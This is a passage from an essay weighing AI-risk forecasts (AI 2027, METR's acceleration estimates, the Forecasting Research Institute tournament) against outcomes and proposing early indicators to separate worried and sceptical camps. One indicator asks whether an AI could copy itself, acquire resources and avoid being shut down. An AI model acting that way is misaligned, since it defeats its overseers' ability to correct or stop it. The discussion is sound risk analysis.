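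The test is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 the part due to AI would be only about 1.2, which the model might well have predicted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge the estimate. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the update was in the right direction, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

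AI 2027's date for a superhuman coder has held up well so far. None exists yet, but the scenario didn't have one arriving until early 2027. In August the team judged that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and in November it estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress has been much faster than METR's long-run trend implied, though titotal considered relying on that trend more sensible than fitting extra parameters to 11 data points.

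The evidence does not support the model's form. The measurements don't favour its curve over steady doubling, and the forecasters no longer rely mainly on time horizons. Their replacement model first moved the date years later, then did not predict the acceleration that made it earlier again. In August Lifland wrote that he was glad he had pushed his forecast later than the original model's, but by November he thought 2027 likely for an even harder milestone. A model can give good answers even if its form is wrong, as did the early climate projections whose errors cancelled. The forecasters deserve credit for judging that progress would be fast, but this is the judgement of a small group of people about a single trend.

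### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI 2027 forecasters largely agree with one another, unlike the 169 people the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2022. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, and most of the others were experts on particular risks. From June to October they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and then joined larger teams that included both superforecasters and experts. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

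The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The two groups argued for months but barely narrowed the gap. But tournament participants also made forecasts about the next few years, and in 2025 the institute scored the ones whose outcomes were known.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all subjects. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four questions about AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to what actually happened, compared with about 25% from experts. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Overall, people who were more worried about extinction were about as accurate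 as those who were less worried.

If you began with equal confidence in the two groups' understanding of AI, counting the four results as one piece of evidence would raise your confidence in the experts to roughly 71%. Counting them as four independent results would raise it to roughly 98%, but the same burst of progress produced all four, so 71% is closer. Even if you then trusted the experts' extinction estimate to the same degree, your own estimate would rise only from 1.7% to about 2.3%. Your estimate is a weighted average of the two groups' estimates, so it can't exceed the experts' 3%, and the tournament gives no evidence that 3% is right.

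Some evidence, from AI forecasters rather than human ones, also suggests that forecasting skill doesn't carry over easily from one kind of question to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match the best people on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe involves many conditional questions.

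### Almost everyone expected too little

In October 2026, Todd published a comparison of forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened, and it shows that the tournament was no exception. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd judged that a forecaster would have done well by assuming that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

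| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
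| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most people on the first two questions and still guessed far too low. One reason was that he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress would last. That was reasonable, but it made him wrong on nearly every question at once because they all depended on the same trend. Like the 17 climate projections, these forecasts provide far fewer independent tests than there are forecasts.

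The errors also went in both directions. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on total employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Forecasters were least accurate about what AI can do in tests and more accurate about how much it changes the economy, and a catastrophe depends on both.

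### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating the danger?

An estimate of catastrophe by 2100 combines the chance that people build very powerful AI by then with the chance of a catastrophe if they do. The record shows that superforecasters were too cautious about how soon powerful AI would come. But they already gave about a 75% chance that AI of roughly human ability or better would exist by 2100. If they became certain of this and changed nothing else, their 0.38% estimate would rise only to about 0.5%. Nearly all of the gap between the camps therefore comes from disagreement about what happens after people build such AI.

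That would settle the matter if the danger didn't depend on speed, but many people, including Carlsmith, think it does. He expected developers to have decades to make AI safe. As an example, two hypothetical superforecasters both start with a risk estimate of about 0.4%.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that powerful AI arrives within ten years | 4% | 4% |
| Risk of extinction if it does | 5% | 0.4% |
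| Risk of extinction if it arrives later or never | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Total | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Total if it arrives within ten years | 5% | 0.4% |

If powerful AI arrives that quickly, the first forecaster should become more worried than the median expert was, while the second has no reason to change their estimate. The two looked identical in 2022 because an overall estimate doesn't show which kind of forecaster gave it. The record of underestimating progress therefore can't by itself show that 0.38% was too low.

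It does give some reason to doubt the second forecaster, because someone who was badly surprised by what AI can do may also poorly understand how hard AI is to control. But being surprised by a mathematics score is weak evidence of this. Sceptics also have only weak evidence in the fact that AI has become far more capable than expected without causing a catastrophe, because the people who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it from systems more powerful than today's.

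### Which early results would separate the camps

An early result can favor one camp over another only if they expect different results. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. The half who were worried about AI gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other half gave 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of twenty.

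The arguments since then suggest some better candidates.

| Early result | What the worried camp should expect | What the sceptical camp should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a fixed research task with each new AI model | It keeps falling, and whole research projects speed up too | It keeps falling, but projects speed up little |
| Work with no automatic check, such as designing useful tests | AI catches up soon after it masters coding | The gap lasts for years |
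| Unwanted behaviour in stronger systems | Fixes that worked on weaker systems stop working | The same fixes keep working |
| The first serious accidents | Companies carry on with similar systems | Companies or governments correct the cause first |

METR has begun to collect data for the first row. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each person one of two AI models. People with Anthropic's newer Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If METR repeats this with each new model, it will have a record of uplift that doesn't depend on staff self-reports. For the second row, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and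 none met the group's standard for an employee.

These two rows mostly test how fast AI will improve. The other two relate more directly to the danger, because they correspond to Carlsmith's steps about whether safe systems are much harder to build and whether people correct small failures before large ones. They are also harder to score, so forecasters should agree in advance on what counts as the same fix or a serious accident. Each forecaster should also state how likely they would consider a catastrophe after each result. If forecasters in the tournament had done this in 2022, we would now know which superforecasters should have changed their minds.

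Forecasts of a disaster in the next few months are a poor early test of views about AI risk, because a few months without one are only weak evidence against a view that gave it a low probability. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, as saying that there is "a reasonable chance" of a world in which a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months. Suppose that means 10%, and that you give equal weight to this view and one with practically no such risk. Six months without such a disaster would lower your confidence in the first view only from 50% to 47%.

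AI companies hold the best evidence for most of these indicators. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic changed more forecasts this year than any public benchmark did, but Anthropic decided which of the findings others could read. Mother Jones notes that companies still decide whether to grant such access. Unless that changes, outside forecasters could keep disagreeing about part of the argument that a company's unpublished results would settle.
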